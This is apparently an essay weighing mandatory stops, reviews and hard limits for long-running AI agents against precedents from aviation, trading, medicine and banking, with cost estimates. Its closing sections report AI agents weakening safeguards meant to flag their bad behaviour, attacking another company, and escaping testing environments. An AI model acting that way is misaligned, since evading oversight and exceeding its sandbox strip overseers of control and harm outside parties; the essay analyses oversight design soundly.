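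Clarification can still help after the halfway point, so the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification is then worse than none is too strong. On a set of coding tasks, telling the agent about a missing rule or limit after 90% of the work raised success from 56% to 68%. So the theatre's manager should still mention the subscribers who want letters only, even on Tuesday afternoon.

Agents were poor at deciding when to ask questions. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two models did ask, their first question came around the middle of the work on average. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on an agent to decide when to involve a person.

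Some users already write their own rules for when an agent should check in. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI. One participant told the AI to report at least once a day, and to ask sooner if it was uncertain. This combines a scheduled stop with one triggered by uncertainty, so the agent may still be supervised if one of them fails. The researchers suggest that agents check in when something is ambiguous or when they reach a milestone.

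Stopping an agent at the right moment is of little use if it can't act on the answer it gets. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on web tasks in which users added or changed instructions partway through, and found that even powerful models had trouble handling the interruptions effectively and efficiently. A manager who corrects the merging rule at nine in the evening should therefore check the next few merges right away instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.

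## What have scheduled stops achieved in other fields?

The formulas for timing a review need error rates and catch rates that few users of agents have measured. Armies, airlines, stock exchanges, hospitals and banks have had compulsory stops for much longer, and in several cases someone has checked whether they worked.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

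The computer's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted that count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the result fell short by about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The error was trivial after a minute, but after the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it had grown to a third of a second, so the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

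| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift in the area the radar searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.028 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 seconds | 687 metres |

The system lost its target after about 20 hours. Restarting the computer reset its clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. A restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day. The battery could then have tracked the Scud, though it might still have missed it.

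Nobody gave the crew such a rule. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials wrote a software correction but didn't work out when the system would fail. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift. They didn't specify how long, because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for the shift to matter. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

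The Army's designers had expected a Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. Developers may make a similar mistake if they test agents on one-hour jobs and then sell them for week-long ones. A vague warning about long sessions would help their customers as little as it helped the crew at Dhahran.

The precedent is otherwise a poor match for agents. The Patriot's error grew in proportion to its running time, so anyone with the Israeli data could have calculated a deadline. Nobody has found an agent fault that grows so predictably. The theatre's merging rule, for instance, was equally wrong in the first minute and the thirtieth hour.

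### Restarting aircraft by law

Aviation regulators have made this kind of deadline a legal duty. In laboratory tests, Boeing discovered that a counter in each of the 787's generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which shuts the unit down. If an airline switched on all four main units at the same time, they would also shut down at the same time, and the aircraft could lose its alternating current in mid-flight. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days.

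The FAA estimated that each power-down would take an hour's work and cost $85. An airline that missed one but did the next on schedule, at 240 days, would still have had eight days to spare.

The FAA called the order an interim measure. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave airlines twelve months to install corrected software and let them stop the power-downs once they had installed it. Installation cost $425, or up to $1,785 on aircraft that needed other updates first. The higher figure would have paid for nearly seven years of power-downs, but the FAA required the repair anyway. That seems right, because airlines can miss a scheduled power-down, and the repair removes the need for one.

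The Airbus A350 had a similar problem. After operators reported that some systems had lost contact with the aircraft's network, analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. The European regulator, EASA, required airlines to reset the aircraft on the ground at least that often. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018) let them end the resets by updating the software. FlightGlobal reports that the larger A380 had the same 149-hour problem and that a software update could end its resets too.

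None of these directives includes an estimate of how many failures the restarts prevented. But when a counter will overflow on a known day, the arithmetic is nearly enough to show that restarting before then prevents the failure.

A restart interval chosen for one fault may be far too long for another. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) describes a separate fault in the 787, which may stop detecting out-of-date data after 51 days of continuous power. An airline restarting its aircraft every 120 days would have had no protection against this fault for more than half of each interval. A law requiring every company to restart its agents each night would have the same weakness, because nobody would have matched the interval to a fault.

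### Restarting servers before they fail

Most software fails at a less predictable time. A server that runs for weeks may gradually use up its memory, leave files locked or accumulate rounding errors until it crashes. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping such programs at quiet times, clearing their internal state and restarting them. They wrote a module that did this and described its use in an AT&T system that collected telephone billing data.

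Suppose a server takes ten days, on average, to become prone to crashing, and then another three months to crash. Recovering from a crash takes two hours, while a planned restart takes ten minutes. With no planned restarts, the server is down for 7.3 hours a year. Restarting it about a fortnight after it becomes crash-prone cuts downtime to 6.8 hours. Restarting it as soon as it becomes crash-prone cuts it to 6.1 hours, only a sixth less than with no planned restarts. The benefit to the operator may be larger, because planned restarts can be scheduled for quiet hours, such as four in the morning.

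The best time to restart a server depends on how its risk of failure changes. In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi extended the 1995 model and proved that waiting a set time before restarting can be best only if the failure rate keeps rising after the server becomes crash-prone. If the rate is constant or falling, it is best to restart at once or never. Nobody has settled whether an agent's failure rate rises during a run, so nobody can yet calculate a restart time for agents this way.

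The evidence for rejuvenation is also thinner than its popularity among researchers suggests. Alonso, Bovenzi and colleagues (2012) counted hundreds of papers on it since 1995, none of which studied its use in real companies. Some commercial products did include it. For example, IBM's software for managing groups of servers could restart a program at a set interval, or when it predicted a failure from measurements of memory and other resources.

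Servers are easier to restart than agents because most of what a server holds in memory is disposable. The telephone company's billing records, for example, were on a disk. An agent's working record may hold corrections and prohibitions that exist nowhere else. Huang and colleagues suggested restarting a long calculation from a saved checkpoint, which preserves most of the work. This suits agents better than a full restart, provided the checkpoint predates the error.

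### Fixed age limits in aircraft maintenance

Airlines used to overhaul many parts at a fixed age, on the theory that parts wear out. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines tested that theory in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense. For each type of part, they plotted the failure rate against the time since manufacture or overhaul.

| How the risk of failure changes with age | Share of part types |
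|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rising steeply | 4% |
| Steady or slowly rising, then rising steeply | 2% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear age at which parts wear out | 5% |
| Low when new, then quickly reaching a steady level | 7% |
| Constant | 14% |
| High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

Only the 6% of parts in the first two rows had a clear age at which replacement would help. For 89%, an age limit could not improve reliability. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains that it could easily do harm, because an overhaul returns a part that has survived its risky early period to the start of that period. The WBDG, a US reference guide for building engineers, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on maximum age would "have little or no effect on the failure rate".

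United's numbers don't apply to every industry. Reliable cites a NASA summary of this study and two later ones, from Sweden and the US Navy, in which 77% to 92% of failures were unrelated to age. Age limits still make sense for parts that corrode, wear away or weaken from repeated stress.

Airlines dropped most of their fixed overhauls. Nowlan and Heap report that the first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled them for seven. They also report large savings and no loss of reliability.

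Condition-based maintenance replaced many of those overhauls. Mechanics look for early signs of trouble and act only when they find one. Suppose metal particles appear in an engine's oil about 100 hours before a bearing fails. Mechanics who test the oil every 50 hours get two chances to find the particles in time, while those who test every 200 hours will miss about half of the failures. Condition-based maintenance therefore still uses a schedule, but mostly for inspections, which don't disturb healthy parts.

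The distinction between inspecting and replacing also applies to AI agents, since a review need not lead to a reset unless it finds a problem. Nowlan and Heap's percentages are for engine parts and don't measure how agents fail.

Some faults show no signs in ordinary use. A backup generator may have been broken for months before a power cut reveals it, so Nowlan and Heap included regular tests for failures that nobody has noticed. A trajectory monitor needs the same kind of test. If it stops working, the company sees no alerts, just as it would if the agent were behaving well, and won't know the monitor has failed until it runs a known bad action through it.

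### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A review every few hours would not have helped Knight Capital, a US broker. On August 1, 2012, the automated router that sent its orders to the stock market malfunctioned. While processing 212 small customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight lost over $460 million.

Shortly before, Knight had installed new code in the router incorrectly. As the SEC explains, this set off a defective function that Knight no longer used but had never removed. The function couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

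Knight's staff had a chance to stop this before it began. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that the system sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. The fault was on the one server of eight that had missed the new code, but they removed that code from the other seven, which activated the old function there too. Restoring an earlier version is also the obvious response to a misbehaving agent, but it is safe only if somebody knows that the earlier version was sound.

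Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't connected to order entry, so it couldn't stop orders when the firm passed its limits. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. If those positions grew steadily, a $500 million cap on their total would have halted trading after about three and a half minutes. If losses also grew steadily, Knight would have lost about $35 million by then.

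US regulators already required something similar. The market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC charged Knight with violating it, and Knight paid $12 million to settle. The case is good evidence of what can happen without a working limit, but it doesn't measure how well the rule protects firms that follow it.

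Limits are hard to set and maintain well. In 2026, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, still listed firms that set unreasonable limits. Some had no procedures to ensure that limits raised for the day were lowered afterwards. Others relied on several separate controls without considering their total exposure. A company could make the same mistake with AI agents by giving each one a sensible budget but never adding the budgets up.

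Hard limits like these carry over well to agents. People can set them without a theory of when an agent becomes unreliable, and they work at machine speed. If the theatre's email tool had refused to send more than 100 messages an hour without confirmation, the manager would have had an hour to hear from the first annoyed subscribers before 800 others got the same email. But a limit on emails wouldn't prevent bad merges, so somebody still has to decide which quantities to limit.

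### Pausing a whole market

Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too fast, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the joint report by US securities and futures regulators, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and the price then steadied and began to recover.

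Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, and some sold for a penny. Regulators responded by introducing pauses for single shares, which caused a different problem on August 24, 2015. Trading halted 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns by buying one and selling the other, but they struggled to do so when either had stopped trading.

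People may also rush to act before a pause. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt whenever its main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. On January 7 trading resumed after the first halt, and the index hit the second limit within a couple of minutes. The authorities suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper by the economist Hui Chen and colleagues, describes how investors who fear being unable to sell later may sell as prices approach the limit, which makes the halt more likely.

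The US version did better in March 2020, when falls of 7% halted the whole market for 15 minutes on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group was assessing its own industry's rules, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 closed lower than it was when the halt began.

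A market pause gives buyers time to notice that prices are too low. The benefit of pausing an agent depends on whether anyone uses the pause. Pausing the theatre's agent from 3:00 to 3:15 a.m. would not help, because the manager would be asleep.

The problems pauses cause may carry over more directly. An agent that can tell it is nearing a limit might change its behaviour, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it ended work too early near the end of its context window. Stopping one agent can also leave others working from incomplete information. If one agent is moving the theatre's records and another is emailing subscribers from the new database, pausing only the first would leave the second with a partial list.

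### Reminders to watch the road

Cars with partial automation can steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. To enforce this, the car warns drivers who seem inattentive, usually with a visual alert and then with sounds. Some systems use a camera to track where the driver is looking, while others only check for slight pressure on the steering wheel.

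The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and updated their software with more prominent reminders. NHTSA closed the investigation the following April, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because some of the updated cars had crashed.

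In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems. It rated eleven poor, two marginal and one acceptable. In a separate study, 14 people drove a Tesla for more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. About half of the warnings appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

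The drivers learned to respond to the reminders, but they could satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel without watching the road. The institute concluded that escalating reminders are very good at changing what drivers do, but that carmakers need better safeguards to make sure drivers also pay more attention.

A "press continue to keep your agent running" prompt has the same flaw. It would show that somebody was at the keyboard, which would help with forgotten agents, but not that they had looked at the work. People tire of approval prompts quickly, so many would probably learn to press the button without thinking, as the drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

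A driver has only seconds to take over, but the theatre's manager can spend ten minutes on a review while the agent waits. An agent's reminder could therefore include a task that requires reading, such as choosing which of two merges is wrong.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is the closest of these precedents to a sign-off. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, someone reads out questions, such as whether this is the right patient, whether they have had antibiotics, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for.

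Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. Health authorities in many countries still adopted the checklist because of these results.

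In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

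In Ontario, the adjusted odds of death were 9% lower with the checklist (95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher). The data are therefore compatible with a useful reduction in deaths, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

The surgeon Lucian Leape replied in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the Ontario hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. They reported near-perfect compliance, but a team can tick every box without having the conversations the checklist calls for. Leape also argued that teams need training and local adaptation, and that three months was too short to see the benefit.

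Later evidence gives this reply some support, though a defender could use it to excuse any failure by saying that the hospitals did it wrong. In a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% as departments adopted the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped their teams put the checklist into practice. Their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at other hospitals in the state rose slightly. However, these hospitals had chosen to finish the programme and may have been improving anyway.

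The lesson for agents is mostly about how a government measures compliance. If it asks the theatre how many of its agent's runs had a completed review, the theatre will soon report 100%. The government would learn more by asking how many planted errors the manager caught.

The checklist also has an advantage over many agent reviews, because a nurse can count the sponges and the count is either right or wrong. The theatre's manager could do something similar before approving an overnight run by checking that the number of old records equals the number of new ones plus the number of merges, then comparing the birth dates in a random sample of merged pairs. The count alone would miss the bad merging rule, because a wrongly merged record still counts as a merge.

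### Two weeks away from the desk

In 1996, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance telling banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Most embezzlers must be constantly present to alter records and answer awkward questions. Someone else does the employee's work during the absence, which must last long enough for pending transactions to clear.

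The rule on time away must also cover remote access. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the Baltimore bank Allfirst, hid losses that had reached $691 million when the bank uncovered them in 2002. The official inquiry found that the bank had let him trade from home and on holiday, which defeated the purpose of the time away. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, had taken only a few days off in 2007.

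Such cases make the rule look more effective than anyone can prove from the data, because nobody hears about the frauds it deterred or the frauds that survived a fortnight's absence. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Median losses are typically about half as large at organisations with compulsory holidays or job rotation as at those without. But organisations that insist on holidays probably have better controls in general, so the holidays may not explain the whole difference.

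An agent that never switches off resembles an employee who never takes a holiday. Suppose the theatre's agent also answers subscribers' emails, and the mother writes to ask why her daughter's tickets have disappeared. The agent checks the database, finds a single account for the household and replies that everything is in order. Every complaint about the agent's mistake comes back to the agent, which answers from the same bad data, even though it isn't trying to conceal anything.

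If a person took over the inbox for two weeks, they would see several emails from people puzzled about missing relatives and might well work out why. This would help only if the agent couldn't reply during that time, just as a trader on leave must be unable to log in. The theatre probably wouldn't need the full two weeks, since an agent handles far more messages in a day than a trader makes deals, but the stop would have to last long enough for complaints to arrive.

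Replacing the agent with another copy of the same model would be much less effective, because the copy would probably accept the same database as correct. A different model working from the old database would be better, but still less likely than a person to flag a mother and daughter sharing a birthday as odd.

### Choosing stops for the theatre's agent

A restart that nobody reviews is useful only if some fault grows with running time and the restart removes it, as with the Patriot's clock. A limit has to act before the harm spreads, which is why Knight needed one between its router and the market rather than in a monitoring tool. For a review to work, the reviewer needs something they can check, like the sponges. The table applies these conditions to five rules the theatre might consider.

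| Rule | Closest precedent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the agent's working record every night | Overhauling parts at a fixed age | Little benefit without a known fault that grows, and a risk of losing corrections |
| Press "continue" every twelve hours | Attention reminders in cars | Catches a forgotten agent, but few errors |
| Confirm after every 100 emails | Limits on a broker's orders | Contains a bad mailing, whatever caused it |
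| Check a sample of merged pairs each evening | Testing an engine's oil | Probably finds the merging rule the first evening |
| Give the inbox to a person for a fortnight | Compulsory leave in banks | Brings out errors that the agent has been explaining away |

The evening check and the limit on emails seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, and neither depends on a theory of how agents deteriorate as they run. If researchers find a fault that worsens with running time, the theatre should add a scheduled restart, with a safety margin as generous as the 787's, until the developer fixes the fault.

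## What would required stops cost in speed, capability and competition?

An evening check of merged records would take the theatre's manager about ten minutes. A rule that stopped the agent every half hour would take up far more time, and little of the extra time would be spent reading. The agent would do nothing while it waited, and the manager would have less time to sell tickets. If each stop also cleared the working record, the agent would have to gather the same information again. Stops this frequent would make some jobs not worth giving to an agent.

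### Waiting

If an agent works for r minutes and then waits w minutes for a person, it is idle for w/(r + w) of the time. An agent that stops every 30 minutes and waits 20 is idle 40% of the time, so ten hours of work takes more than 16 hours. Halving the wait reduces the idle share to 25%. If the rule counts steps instead of minutes, faster agents are idle for a larger share of the time. An agent that works twice as fast reaches its limit after 15 minutes and, with the same 20-minute wait, is idle 57% of the time.

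Queues can cause such waits even when each review is quick. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each of which works for 30 minutes before a five-minute review. The reviewer needs 50 minutes to review all ten, so each agent spends 20 of every 50 minutes waiting or under review, which is again 40%. Seven agents with well-staggered stops would not have to queue, but the reviewer would have no time for anything else.

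A required stop can delay a job longer if it falls at night or on a weekend, when no one is there to review the work. If the theatre's manager goes home at six, an agent that stops at nine in the evening waits until nine the next morning. With a twelve-hour run limit, a 32-hour job that started at nine on Monday morning would be held overnight on both Monday and Tuesday, and would finish at five on Wednesday afternoon instead of five on Tuesday. A rule that required one review per working day, at a time the theatre chose, would delay the job by minutes.

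An agent can also keep working during a review if its output is only a proposal. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight software projects. The agent fixes failing tests, writes features that Holloran requested the night before, and submits the changes. Holloran reviews and merges them, and the next run picks up from there. The theatre's agent could list its proposed merges in a separate file and keep copying records while the manager read the list. It would still have to wait before sending emails.

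### Reviewers' time

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the people. At the August ratio, each person is responsible for 24.8 hours of agent work every day. If reviewing that work takes 5% as long as doing it, review uses about 1.2 hours of the person's day.

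The ratio has since risen to an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the top 1% of the company's own daily Codex users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

| Agent work per person per day | Review takes 1% of agent time | 5% | 10% |
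|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 hours (OpenAI research, August) | 15 minutes | 1.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 45.6 hours (OpenAI research, October) | 27 minutes | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 60 hours (heaviest OpenAI users, June) | 36 minutes | 3 hours | 6 hours |

The percentages are assumptions. Researchers already spend some of this time checking their agents' work, so a rule would add less than the table shows. But a requirement set as a share of agent time becomes harder to meet as people run more agents. If each person's agents did 20 workdays of work a day, reviewing 5% of that time would fill the person's working day. Review time would grow more slowly under a rule tied to particular actions or to a sample of fixed size.

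### Review as a bottleneck

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

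AI probably caused only part of that increase. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, allowed for trends that affected everyone, and attributed a rise of about 46% to AI use. They found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target; the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

The number of changes across the company tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

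These figures give a rough estimate of how much more reviewing a rule requiring human review would demand. For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, of which people reviewed about 211. Returning to 89% coverage would have meant reviewing 276, about 30% more than they did, and reviewing every change would have meant nearly 50% more. The company could have met either target by finding more reviewers. Without them, its output would probably have grown more slowly under the rule.

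Reversals did not increase as human review thinned out, but the data are too coarse to show that review had been adding little. Counting reversals misses security flaws, incidents that take months to appear, and code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets.

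*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites evidence of the same queue in data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. When their organisations' AI use was highest, the median change spent 5.4 times as long in review as when it was lowest, and 31% more changes went through with no review. Faros has a commercial interest in these findings, but their direction matches what He and colleagues found.

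Automated reviewers relieve some of the pressure of high review volume. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on surveys and interviews with developers, found no evidence that these tools eliminate the problem. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

People also seem to review less as they automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. For the contributors it calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A law requiring review would therefore burden companies most where they have automated most and people now check least.

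### Stops that pay for themselves

Some interruptions save more work than they add. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' tasks. Among tasks judged successful that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several earlier systems in which agents working with people outperformed agents working alone.

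This is good evidence that stopping can be worthwhile, but it only weakly supports making stops compulsory. The researchers chose when to step in, often presumably because they had seen a problem or knew something the agent didn't. A timer would interrupt smooth runs as often as troubled ones. OpenAI's figure also covers only successful tasks, and nobody can tell how much the interventions helped without knowing how many failed tasks involved one.

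OpenAI estimated that by October agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. Part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models.

Success without help also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents had to stop every two hours in both kinds of work, the stops would more often be unnecessary when monitoring training runs. But these rates, like METR's time horizons, don't measure whether agents finish tasks safely.

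The amount of human review needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. A rule that set the required reliability and let companies decide how to achieve it would reward them for choosing the second system, while a rule that fixed the number of reviews would not.

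A limit on long runs would make little difference to many agents. The same work cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The limit would mainly affect the minority that work for hours.

### Work that needs long runs

In January 2026 the coding company Cursor announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" after running for a week without human intervention (Goldman, 2026). Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the project used thousands of agents and that Cursor never intended outsiders to use the browser. It was more a demonstration than a useful product, but companies could apply the same method to software they need.

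If the agents had stopped every 30 minutes and waited 20 minutes for an answer, that week's work would have taken nearly twelve days, even with somebody answering all night. If people had answered only during a 40-hour working week, the agents would have worked about 24 hours a week and taken seven weeks. One review each morning would have added perhaps an hour or two in total. A rule requiring approval only before payments, deletions or messages to outsiders might not have interrupted the work at all.

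Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) mentions scientific computing jobs that could take an agent days or weeks, such as rewriting old Fortran programs in a modern language and rebuilding numerical solvers. These jobs suit long runs because the agent can test its results against a reference, and a person is needed only occasionally. OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős conjecture, work that would have been hard to divide into half-hour pieces.

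A pause that leaves the working record intact only delays such a project, but clearing the record can set it back much further. Anthropic advises keeping a file of failed approaches and why they failed, because without it later sessions try the same dead ends again. If an agent is reset every twelve hours and spends two hours after each reset retrying dead ends, it wastes a sixth of its working time. Keeping the file avoids most of that loss.

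The hardest loss to measure is the work nobody attempts, because there is no record of it. OpenAI argues that more capable models let businesses fix processes that once demanded too much specialist time. A required review would reverse some of that gain. Suppose an agent could tidy the theatre's mailing list for $5, and the result would be worth $30. If a required review took $40 of the manager's time, the job would no longer be worth doing, and the theatre would miss out on a $25 gain.

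Many of the abandoned tasks would be like this one, worth doing only because they take little effort. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves from the value it adds. Its example is an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher far longer to make without AI but isn't very important to the project. Counting the hours people would have needed for these tasks would greatly overstate the loss. But a few may turn out to matter a great deal, and nobody can identify those in advance.

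### What happens when a rule restricts one kind of agent

A company can quickly shift work to other models when it restricts some of them, as OpenAI did with its Astra models. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

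Those three numbers imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and some researchers said they found other uses for computing power they could no longer use on Astra.

This evidence covers one week of research and training at one company, not customers' use of agents. Computing power is also a poor measure of results. Researchers may have filled the freed machines with less valuable experiments, in which case the real loss was greater than 2%.

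Companies that use agents would probably respond similarly to a rule that applied only to some agents. If the law required a stop after eight hours, a business might divide the job among several agents that each run for seven. If it applied only to the most capable models, the business might use a weaker one. Whether this defeats the rule depends on its purpose. Moving work from Astra to models with weaker hacking abilities reduced the risk that worried OpenAI. But dividing the theatre's job among several agents would leave the merging rule in place if each agent passed it on to the next. A business could also run a model on its own machines, outside any provider's controls.

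### Rival firms and rival countries

Companies that sell agents compete on how long the agents can work alone. The *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) reports that in one week in August, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended the time their coding agents could run unattended. A provider that stopped its agents more often than its rivals would risk losing customers, and a customer that stopped its agents more often might also lose business.

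Agents are valuable enough to make interrupting them a real concern. In OpenAI's October survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best agents. That estimate is for losing the agents altogether. Required stops take away only part of their value, and how much depends on the rule. If a project depends on agents for half its duration and on people for the rest, it takes a third longer when the agents are idle 40% of the time. A ten-minute review once a day lengthens it by less than 1%.

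If the United States required stops and China didn't, American companies might lose ground to Chinese ones. Businesses anywhere could also avoid a provider's limits by running agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

A rule about how businesses use agents would not necessarily favour foreign models. An American theatre would have to follow it whether its agent ran on an American model, a Chinese one or a downloaded one. Its competitors are mostly other local theatres, which would have to follow it too. A software company that sells worldwide would be in a weaker position, because its foreign rivals could use agents without the required stops.

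The argument against required stops is strongest for AI companies' own research, where slower agents could delay the next model. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. But some of the most serious incidents have also happened inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. Exempting research would protect the companies' speed, but it would also exempt some of the agents that most need supervision.

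### Liability, incidents and common rules

Incidents also cause delays. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A ten-minute daily review would stop an agent that otherwise runs continuously for about 61 hours a year, so two weeks of lost running time equals five and a half years of reviews. If daily reviews prevented one two-week halt every five years, they would save slightly more running time than they used. Nobody has shown that they would have prevented this one, and OpenAI halted training rather than customers' agents.

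Liability can make careful companies more competitive. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. Companies that expect to pay for the harm their agents do have less reason to skip reviews.

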